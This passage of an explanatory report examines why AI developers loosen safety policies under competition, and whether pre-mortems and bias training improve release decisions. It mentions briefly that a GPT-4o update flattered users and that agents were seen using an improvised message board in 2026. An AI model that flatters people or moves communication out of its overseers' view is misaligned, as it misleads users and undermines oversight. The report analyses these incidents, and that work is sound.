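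One proposed way to distinguish drift from learning is to look at what prompts a developer to change its safety policy. If the developer is learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face intrusion, which fits learning. Anthropic's revised policy fits drift: it said the company would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports. Two revisions are far too few to establish a pattern.

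The test also can't distinguish drift from a deliberate change, because a company that knowingly loosens its rules as rivals catch up would produce the same pattern. Anthropic openly explained its change as a response to other developers, whereas NASA's engineers didn't think they were departing from any standard. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse. To tell drift from deliberate change, a researcher would have to check whether the people who revised a rule knew they were lowering a standard.

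### When people believe what pays

Incentives can bias judgment by changing what people believe, so the two explanations need not be rivals, as the objection treats them. In motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion they want by examining unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. For example, a manager whose shares will gain value from a launch may sincerely come to believe that the model is safe.

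The housing bubble of the 2000s offers a rare test of whether people knew about a danger or had come to believe there wasn't one. Banks had bundled home loans, many of them to risky borrowers, into securities for investors, and many people later assumed that the bankers had seen the crash coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how mid-level managers in this business bought and sold their own homes, where they would bear the losses themselves. Managers who expected a crash should have sold, or at least not bought more. The study compared the managers with stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and with lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

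The managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, often by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, and their property did significantly worse than the other groups'. Most of them evidently didn't expect a crash, which is hard to reconcile with amoral calculation. Cheng and colleagues point out that the managers could have hedged in ways that property records don't show, and that even a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. The results are therefore better evidence that the managers' beliefs were sincere than that pay distorted them. Cheng and colleagues stress that mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other. For example, a lender who thinks house prices never fall has even less reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

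Nobody seems to have run a similar test at AI developers. Marks's remark that senior staff worry most is some evidence against simple wishful thinking, since they probably have the most to gain from success. Hubinger's estimate is also no lower than those of researchers elsewhere. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

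But motivated reasoning could affect a different belief, that one's own company should build AI. An employee who accepts that AI is extremely dangerous can still find this easy to believe, because it lets them keep an interesting, well-paid job with a clear conscience. An audit that only asked staff how dangerous AI is would miss this bias.

Suspecting people of motivated reasoning doesn't show that they are wrong, and the same suspicion applies to critics of AI developers. Organisations that campaign against AI development rely on donors who are worried about AI, so their staff also have a financial reason to believe what they do. An auditor needs evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning evidence that people treated welcome and unwelcome findings differently. The easiest way to collect some is to check whether people with nothing at stake reach a different conclusion from the same file.

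### The bet on staying in the race

Some people at AI developers argue for going ahead for reasons that require neither bias nor greed. They say that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier than without one, because a company that drops out loses its influence over regulation and industry practice and leaves the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's safety policy includes a version of this argument.

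Whether the argument works depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if the careful developer dropped out. If it stays, its better safety practices lower the chance by 3 percentage points, but the additional competition makes everyone hurry, which raises the chance by 2. The chance is then 19%, so the developer should stay. But two honest people could easily disagree about whether the extra hurry adds 2 points or 4, and if it adds 4, the chance is 21% and the developer should leave.

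Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic and publicly described the danger from AI as grave, but only Coxon resigned. They may disagree about whether one person's or one company's departure would make anyone safer. They may also hold different values, which a catalogue of biases can't settle. Some people, for example, think it wrong to take part in a gamble with other people's lives even if someone else would take their place.

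Parts of the argument can still be checked. According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic think no rival would act as responsibly. A commenter on the essay about irresponsible companies finds it worrying that people at so many AI companies think theirs would use power better than whoever replaced it. At most one company can be the most responsible, so if people at several companies believe theirs is, all but one of these groups are ranking their own company too high, a bias called overplacement.

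Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so even a perfectly unbiased company would continue. The remedy is an agreement that binds everyone. The lawmakers behind the three state laws ask for one in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), saying that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead treats the race as a reason not to pause, arguing that America can't because China won't.

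Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and campaigns for regulation, doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, so "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, the companies helped create the pressure they now cite. That strengthens the case against their past lobbying, but it doesn't settle what a company should do today if its rivals won't stop.

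### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when a company learns more about a danger, or when all its competitors have to slow down too.

| Explanation | Better information about the danger | A binding slowdown for everyone | What internal records should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bias | Changes the decision if people reason about it properly | Removes no errors, but leaves more time to find them | Unjustified confidence, even among people with nothing to gain |
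| Amoral calculation | Changes little, unless it makes harm more costly for the company | Changes the decision if the penalties are large enough | Knowledge of the danger, and a decision to accept it for gain |
| Normalization of deviance | One more warning changes little, but an outsider who sees the whole pattern may object | Reduces the pressure, but people keep the lower standard | Sincere belief that the risk is acceptable, with each exception resting on the last |
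| Motivated reasoning | Changes the decision only if the evidence is hard to explain away | Helps, because caution no longer costs a company its position | Tougher questions about bad news than about good news |
| A considered bet | Changes the decision if it alters the comparison with what rivals would do | Removes the main reason for going ahead | An explicit argument, with conditions under which the company would stop |

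A company could easily write down a noble argument to present amoral calculation as a considered bet. The most useful part of the record is therefore the conditions under which the company would stop, provided that it states them in advance and outsiders can see whether it keeps to them.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August shows that these predictions are hard to apply. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI still faced competition, so new information appears to have changed the decision. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. If so, the claim that better judgment would change nothing is too strong.

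However, the intrusion also changed OpenAI's incentives. After one widely reported break-in, a second would have been very expensive for a company preparing to sell shares. The delay was also short. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Information affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but little evidence suggests that it affected whether OpenAI kept competing to build more powerful models.

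Information that outsiders don't have would provide a better test, because it can change what staff believe without immediately changing the company's reputation. For example, Anthropic decided in February to discard three days of training because of the model's odd notes, which only its staff had seen. But three days is a small loss, so we can't infer from this decision what the company would do if caution meant losing several months.

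An investigator should therefore give competition more weight as an explanation when the company had more to lose by being cautious. Competition is a plausible reason for refusing to abandon a frontier model while rivals continue, and training in cognitive biases is unlikely to change that choice. It is a much weaker reason for failing to ask uneasy testers for examples, or to check whether other teams have seen similar alerts before restarting a test, because those steps would have taken a few days at most.

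## Does a pre-mortem lead to better decisions?

Extra days before a release help only if someone thinks of the right things to check. A pre-mortem is a short exercise meant to produce such ideas. Before carrying out a plan, the team assumes the plan has already failed and writes down why. Kahneman and colleagues recommend the exercise in their checklist for executives as the remedy for underestimating the worst case. Pre-mortems are popular but little studied. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, contrasted 278,000 Google results with the five studies that made up most of the evidence since 2007.

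Trials provide fairly good evidence that pre-mortems lead teams to think of more reasons for failure and become less confident. There is less evidence that teams make better plans as a result, and hardly any that they fail less often. The participants included students, cadets, auditors, defence engineers and game designers, but nobody who was deciding whether to release an AI system.

### Klein's procedure

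In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a typical session:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given. They keep going until the list is complete.
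5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

McDermott (2023), who learned the pre-mortem from Klein, runs it in less than half an hour and adds a round in which people write down what they could do to prevent the failure. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, take about three hours. They write in silence for up to 20 minutes and then work out a response to each risk together, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report from EFCOG, an association of such contractors. They can also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

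Practitioners disagree about what the leader should do in a pre-mortem. In an example from McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the project leader reads first, to show the others that honesty is safe. Koller and Lovallo think neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. An independent facilitator seems the safer choice, since groups use fewer of the available facts when a leader promotes a solution early, but nobody appears to have tested this.

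### Why it might work

One proposed reason pre-mortems might help is that they treat failure as certain. If a leader asks what might go wrong, people who believe in the plan can answer that probably nothing will. If the leader asks them to assume the plan has failed, they have to explain why, and most people find it easier to explain an event than to imagine one.

The other mechanism is that a pre-mortem gives people permission to voice doubts. McDermott describes a 2022 class where Klein showed participants an agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When Klein asked who had silently questioned it, many people, including McDermott, raised their hands. Klein had arranged the agenda badly on purpose. In a pre-mortem, finding fault is the task, so people can do it without seeming disloyal. *Bias Busters* describes team members competing to name the most worrying problem.

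One of Klein's own examples is a team that was preparing software for military planners. During a pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

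Treating failure as certain could help someone planning alone, but permission to voice doubts matters only in a group whose members have doubts and a reason to hide them. One Challenger engineer, for example, feared a catastrophe but didn't think it was his place to speak.

### A release that has already failed

Suppose an AI company plans to release a chatbot update next Tuesday, and the tests look good. Eight people hear a summary of the plan. The facilitator tells them that three months have passed, and that the company has had to withdraw the update and apologise. They write for five minutes and then read out their reasons. Here are four of them, with what the team decides to do:

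| Reason for the failure | Check before Tuesday | Result that would delay the release |
|---|---|---|
| A tester: "It told people whatever they wanted to hear." | Ask both versions for an opinion of 50 bad business plans | The update praises more of them than the current version does |
| An engineer: "We trained it to be liked, then tested whether people liked it." | Have specialists rate 200 answers without knowing which version wrote them | The update's answers are less accurate |
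| A support manager: "The safeguards didn't work in Portuguese." | Repeat the refusal tests in ten languages | The update fails twice as often in any of them as in English |
| An executive: "Some users set out to embarrass us." | At first none. The facilitator asks what the company could have done about those users, and the team arranges a day of hostile testing | The testers obtain dangerous instructions |

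Klein's procedure doesn't require the last column. Without it, the team could run all four checks, get bad results and still talk itself into releasing on Tuesday.

An invented example is weak evidence, because its writer decides what the team thinks of. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers had already said that the model felt slightly off, so they had little need of a pre-mortem to give them permission to speak. It might still have helped by making them explain an imagined failure, which could have turned "slightly off" into "it flatters people". A pre-mortem would probably have helped less with OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July 2026. Staff on one team had seen agents using an improvised message board in May, but unless one of them had been invited to the pre-mortem, nobody there would have known about it.

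This is an argument for inviting people from several teams, who need not all be technical. Dickinson describes a 2014 study by Faily and colleagues in which people with no IT background readily contributed to a pre-mortem on cybersecurity risks.

### What the 30% figure measures

In a 1989 paper, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who thought about it as a possibility. Klein cited the paper when he wrote that imagining an event as having already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. They were also more cautious than many who cite them, writing that the technique "might improve decision-making", in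 a passage quoted by the Journal of Accountancy.

A team with limited time needs to know whether the extra reasons are serious. Suppose it would normally list ten reasons for failure, two of them serious. With 30% more reasons, it would have thirteen, of which two to five could be serious. If only two are, the team has to check three more reasons without learning of another serious problem.

The size of the increase may also depend on which method the pre-mortem is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with asking people to imagine the worst case. In an experiment with 72 people, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions people produced, though the kinds of reasons differed. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex plan, people using the pre-mortem produced more reasons. A company that already asks its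 staff to imagine the worst case may therefore gain little by switching to pre-mortems.

The Savannah River contractors have the longest practical record. Over nearly eight years, 39 pre-mortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. EFCOG also examined 425 risks from projects' official registers and found that 313 (74%) had come from pre-mortems. The rest came from later reviews that went through each project activity by activity. The pre-mortems' share may be this high partly because they came first. The later reviews could add only risks that weren't already listed, so they might have found most of the 313 too. The 26% that the pre-mortems missed are more informative, because they show that a company shouldn't rely on a pre-mortem alone.

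### Lower confidence

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to judge a plan for an epidemic of H1N1 flu. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. For a release decision, people's confidence at the end of the meeting matters most. The recovery may be reasonable if the solutions were good, but it could also mean that people feel reassured once they have written something next to each problem.

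Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence in an experiment with 53 students. The plan was to email students telling them to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Certainty alone can't explain this, since imagining a success also treats the outcome as certain. In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. It seems that a pre-mortem can lower confidence even when people work alone and don't need permission to disagree. However, the samples were small, and the students' careers didn't depend on the plan.

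Confidence may drop merely because people have explained a failure. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues had people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely than the others did. If explaining a failure also makes it seem more likely, a pre-mortem will lower confidence in an excellent plan as well as a bad one.

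### Who needs to be less confident?

A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and some aren't. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, gave people a general-knowledge quiz and asked how well they had done. Those who had just received an unexpected gift overrated themselves, but the confidence of those in their ordinary mood matched their results. An exercise that made everyone less sure would have corrected the first group's overconfidence and made the second group underconfident.

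The same thing can happen with releases. Suppose three teams each estimate the chance that their model has no serious fault, and a pre-mortem lowers every estimate by 15 percentage points (invented figures):

| Team | Estimate before | Estimate after | True chance | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 75% | 60% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 75% | 90% | 0 | 15 points |
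| Underconfident | 70% | 55% | 90% | 20 points | 35 points |

If the company releases a model only when the team is at least 80% sure, the pre-mortem stops the overconfident team from releasing a model that should have failed this standard, but it also stops the well-calibrated team from releasing one that should have passed. The company could have got the same result by subtracting 15 points from every estimate, without holding a meeting.

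A pre-mortem improves a team's judgment only if it lowers confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. The flu and password experiments cannot show whether it does, because each used a single plan and nobody knew how likely that plan was to work. A developer might still welcome a general drop in confidence when a mistake could be catastrophic and a needless delay would do little harm. In that case, the developer should describe the exercise as a safety margin, because it has no evidence that the exercise makes its teams' judgment more accurate.

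### Do the plans get better?

The best evidence on how pre-mortems affect plans comes from a 2016 study by Dan Gallop and colleagues, which compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. They recruited 101 experienced managers and engineers, mostly from government and the defence industry, and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two methods, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo and recommend changes. The upgrade would make the torpedo explode near its target instead of on contact.

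A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan counted if it scored above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The pre-mortem teams did better on both risks and changes. They were also better at finding the "black swans", serious and hard-to-predict problems that had arisen in the real project the exercise was based on.

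Finding those problems is a much better test than counting reasons, because the answers come from what really happened. But the test covered only one project. The 101 participants also worked in only about 17 to 25 teams, and each team gave a joint answer, so the effective sample is smaller than 101. Requiring creativity may also have favoured the pre-mortem, because some of the most important risks are dull. A failed release, for example, often has a problem that nobody tested for. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so its advantage may not have extended to everything he measured.

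Research on auditors provides some support. In *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (2009), Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa tested ways for audit teams to think of possible frauds. Dickinson reports that, among 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, the pre-mortem produced more and better ideas than brainstorming.

A team can also identify the right problem and not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, who did pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, yet few teams simplified their games. The study had no comparison group, so the few that did may have done so because of the pre-mortem. Still, an AI developer could easily do as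 most of the teams did, adding a filter for every risk on its list while keeping the feature and launch date that cause most of those risks.

### Blaming the weather

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran the largest set of experiments, with 2,345 participants, and their results are less encouraging. People made a prediction or set themselves a goal, and some then did a pre-mortem. Depending on the study, others did a "preparade", in which they imagined success, a "preflection", in which they imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or no exercise. In each exercise, people listed at least two reasons for the imagined outcome. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

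| Study | Participants | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. But people who did a pre-mortem were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

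Some of this blame was probably fair. A person who predicts a basketball result can't affect the game, and an injured player is bad luck. Bad luck is a weaker excuse for someone who imagines missing a health goal. The preparade may also explain part of the difference in confidence, if imagining success made people more confident than they would have been if they had imagined neither outcome.

The finding about action matters most to a company, because a pre-mortem that makes people more pessimistic but changes nothing is a waste of time. It conflicts with a trial by Luth and colleagues, described by Dickinson, in which 187 students worked in teams and took steps to improve their results after a pre-mortem. Teamwork may explain the difference, since Gandhi and colleagues tested people who worked alone, with no colleague to ask how they could prepare for the problems they named. Klein's procedure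 also gives somebody the job of revising the plan, whereas Gandhi's participants could simply move on.

AI developers can easily blame a failure on outside causes, such as malicious users, a careless partner or a competitor that forced everyone to hurry, and all of these can be real. McDermott's closing question, about what each person can do to reduce the chance of a fiasco, and the facilitator's question to the executive in the example both look like sensible remedies, but neither seems to have been tested on its own.

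### Do fewer plans fail?

Only the experiment with trainee officers in *Premortem light* (2016) comes close to answering this question. At Michigan Technological University, 48 trainees (52 in a later account) tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its normal way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one idea and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

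This design compares each team with itself, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. The trial also measured what people did, which most of the other trials didn't. But the challenges were short, the teams saw their mistakes at once, and those mistakes had only minor consequences. An AI company may not discover for months that a release has gone wrong.

The cadets' gain may not have come from imagining failure, either. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (2023), Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses what it wants to achieve, what could help or get in the way, and what it will do. They had 119 teams of three solve puzzles, and the results suggested that teams performed better after a preview than without one. The preview focuses on success, so if it works as well as a pre-mortem, the benefit could come from discussing the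 plan in a structured way, whether the team imagines success or failure. Testing this would require a trial that compares the two methods directly.

Major AI releases are too rare to show whether pre-mortems prevent failures, but a large software company could test this on small updates. It could randomly choose which updates get a pre-mortem, then count the faults users find in each group. If 10% of updates failed without a pre-mortem and 7% failed with one, the company would need about 2,700 updates in total to detect the difference reliably.

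### When the decision has already been made

Even a perfect list of risks may come too late to affect the main decision. Koller and Lovallo write that teams do a pre-mortem after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the project's risks rather than reconsider it. They see this as an advantage, because people can speak more freely when they aren't threatening the project. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem generally won't cause a company to abandon a plan, but that the plan "will probably be tweaked in ways that everybody will recognize as beneficial". The game developers behaved much as he predicted.

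Small changes are useful if the plan is basically sound. If the model shouldn't be released at all, the company needs to hold the pre-mortem while it can still cancel the release, but people with a stake in the launch may then be as guarded as in any other meeting. The company might therefore have to choose between getting frank answers and getting them in time to stop a launch.

An AI company faces a similar choice over whether to write the answers down. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, used the method on American defence strategies. They recommend it, but worried that opponents of a strategy would quote the list of problems against it, or that somebody would leak the list to the press or Congress. So they held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Lawyers at an AI company might well advise the same, since a list of predicted disasters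 would look terrible in court if one of them happened. But without the list, the company could never check which predictions had been right, or whether anyone had acted on them.

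## Do bias training and decision checklists improve decisions?

Bias training is meant to bring a lasting improvement in how people reason, whatever they are deciding, whereas a pre-mortem has to be repeated for every plan. Procedures such as checklists are meant to make decisions depend less on how well people reason. Trials show that training improves people's scores on tests of the biases it covers, sometimes for months, and a few suggest that it also helps with unfamiliar problems. Some procedures help and others may do harm, depending on what they require people to do. Most participants were students, doctors or intelligence analysts, and none of the trials seems to have involved an AI developer.

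### A video and a game

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments for a research agency of the US intelligence services. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tend to bring out the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their choices had been and did practice problems.

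The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and projection, which means assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Scores for overall bias changed as follows:

| | Right after training | Two or three months later |
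|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | −46% | −35% |
| First experiment, video | −19% | −20% |
| Second experiment, game | −32% | −24% |
| Second experiment, video | −26% | −19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of each drop may come from taking a similar test a second time. About a fifth of the participants also left before the last test. The difference between the game and the video is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, although the game also took twice as long.

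Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, both groups started at about 35 points out of 100. After training, the video group scored 69 and the game group scored 59, even though the video group was worse at avoiding the biases. A company that lectures its staff on biases and then quizzes them on the definitions would not be measuring how well they avoid them.

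### A race on a cold day

People who expect a test on biases can watch out for them, but hardly anyone does this at work. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore disguised the test as a case study in another course. They offered the first of the two games to business students in Paris, and lecturers in the other course gave the same students the case without mentioning any connection. Some students happened to get the case before they had played.

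In the case, which is modelled on the Challenger launch, each student runs a car racing team and must either race or withdraw. Withdrawing would definitely cost money, but an engine failure would cost much more. The engine is almost sure to fail in that day's cold. To see this, a student has to compare two graphs with different scales, one of the races in which an engine failed and the other of the races without a failure. The first graph alone seems to show no link between temperature and engine failure.

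Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. That is about one extra good decision for every seven or eight students trained. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but its percentages give 19%, which is also the figure in the publisher's abstract. The benefit lasted reasonably well. Of the students who had played six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days, but the difference was not significant.

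Students chose their own training sessions, so the better decision makers may have signed up early. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only the 50 students who trained within a day before or after doing the case. The gap was even larger among them, 50% against 86%, but this is a rough estimate because the group was so small.

A stronger objection is that the training may only have made students more cautious, which would have produced the same result because withdrawing was the right answer. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but a person can be confident in a cautious choice. The students' written reasons don't settle the question either. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but they gave hardly any more against it and paid no more attention to temperature. A second case, in which the engine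 was safe and withdrawing was the mistake, would have shown whether the training had improved their judgment or only made them more cautious. At an AI developer, training that only adds caution could lead a team to hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.

### Larger reviews and longer courses

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Compared with control groups, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. The game's effect looks larger, because it reduced overall bias by more than a full standard deviation in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. But that figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it isn't directly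 comparable with the review's average.

This effect is far too small to support the University of Queensland's claim that training can reverse erroneous thinking, made in *Change my mind* (2025), a press statement about the review. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and they left open whether the gains carry over to decisions outside the classroom.

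Studies disagree about which biases training reduces most. Swaryandini and colleagues list representativeness among those that seem hard to overcome, but it improved more than anchoring or projection in the second Pittsburgh experiment. The test questions may explain this. Once people learn that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone, they can apply that rule mechanically to every question of that type. They have no comparable rule for judging how much others differ from them, and the video's effect on projection had nearly vanished after three months.

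Longer training may do much better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in all. The class greatly reduced four errors: honouring sunk costs, inferring causes from correlations, overlooking opportunity costs, and ignoring regression to the mean (extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). The effects exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months. The class did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds. Bishop describes a course in which students practised using a rule in situations where people often fail to see that it applies. Students who choose such a class may be unusually willing to learn from it. Still, a semester of training is feasible for the few people at a company who decide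 on releases.

Training can also help professionals, at least briefly. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 56 experts who had worked on a European government's assessment of dangers such as floods and terrorism, along with 116 students. The session of about 40 minutes consisted of a lecture and the racing case, this time as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups. Before training, the experts had shown less of it than the students, even on questions outside their field.

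However, Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested everyone immediately after the training and had no untrained group for comparison. The questions were mostly puzzles about how to test a rule, so the results don't show that the experts went on to make better risk assessments. Both groups still had a bias blind spot, which was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed.

### Forecasts of real events

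Forecasting provides better evidence that training can help with real questions. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, and the team randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters had been 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones over the four years.

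The measure was the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster says 70% and the event occurs, the squared gap is 0.3², or 0.09. A 10% improvement would lower that to 0.081, equivalent to a forecast of 71.5%. The gain on any one question is small, but it came from very little training, and the lesson could not have included the answers.

Much of the training taught methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened before and revising a forecast when news arrived. It also warned about biases, and Chang and colleagues could not tell which parts had helped. The forecasters also had the advantage of learning how their predictions turned out. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. A safety team can get similar feedback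 by predicting how many faults users will find, but it can't practise on catastrophes, and skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to the other.

### Doctors on the lookout for bias

Medicine has tested bias training on the kind of problem its students will actually face, with less success. The training that Pat Croskerry promotes is called "cognitive forcing", because doctors learn to make themselves take a step against a bias when one is likely. In a trial from 2014, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on this, while 46 others had the time for private study. The seminar covered availability bias and search satisficing. More than three weeks later, the students diagnosed cases designed to provoke these errors:

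| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was significant. The trial was not randomised and could probably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so a small benefit is possible. But the first two rows show that both groups proposed a second diagnosis more often in cases that had none than in cases that had one. The students were willing to search further but didn't know enough to tell when there was something to find, so advice to keep looking may not help.

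O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist for doctors to use during each case. The checklist, called SLOW, has four prompts: Are you sure? What is lacking? Could the opposite be true? What is the worst case? Doctors and medical students who used it solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, compared with 3.1 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the people who started the trial didn't finish it properly, so the result is unreliable as evidence for or against the checklist.

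Twenty other volunteers talked through their reasoning in interviews. Most of them had the checklist, and those who did generally liked it. O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it had made the volunteers' plans safer. In the trial, though, people with the checklist did not take significantly longer than people without it, so it may not even have slowed them down. A company that judges its bias training by how much staff liked it could easily conclude that a useless course had worked.

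Other trials in medicine have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder from written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a study in which final-year medical students did better after similar teaching. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, summarises a review that found most health-related debiasing methods partially successful. But Norman (2016) concludes in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits.

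Procedures that make doctors use their knowledge look more promising. In structured reflection, a doctor reviews a first diagnosis and lists the findings that fit it, those that don't, and the alternatives. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a 2016 review, cites research in which it roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis among trainee doctors. If half of their diagnoses were right before, about two-thirds would be right afterwards. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, doctors also improved when they analysed their first ideas about kidney cases, but about a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong.

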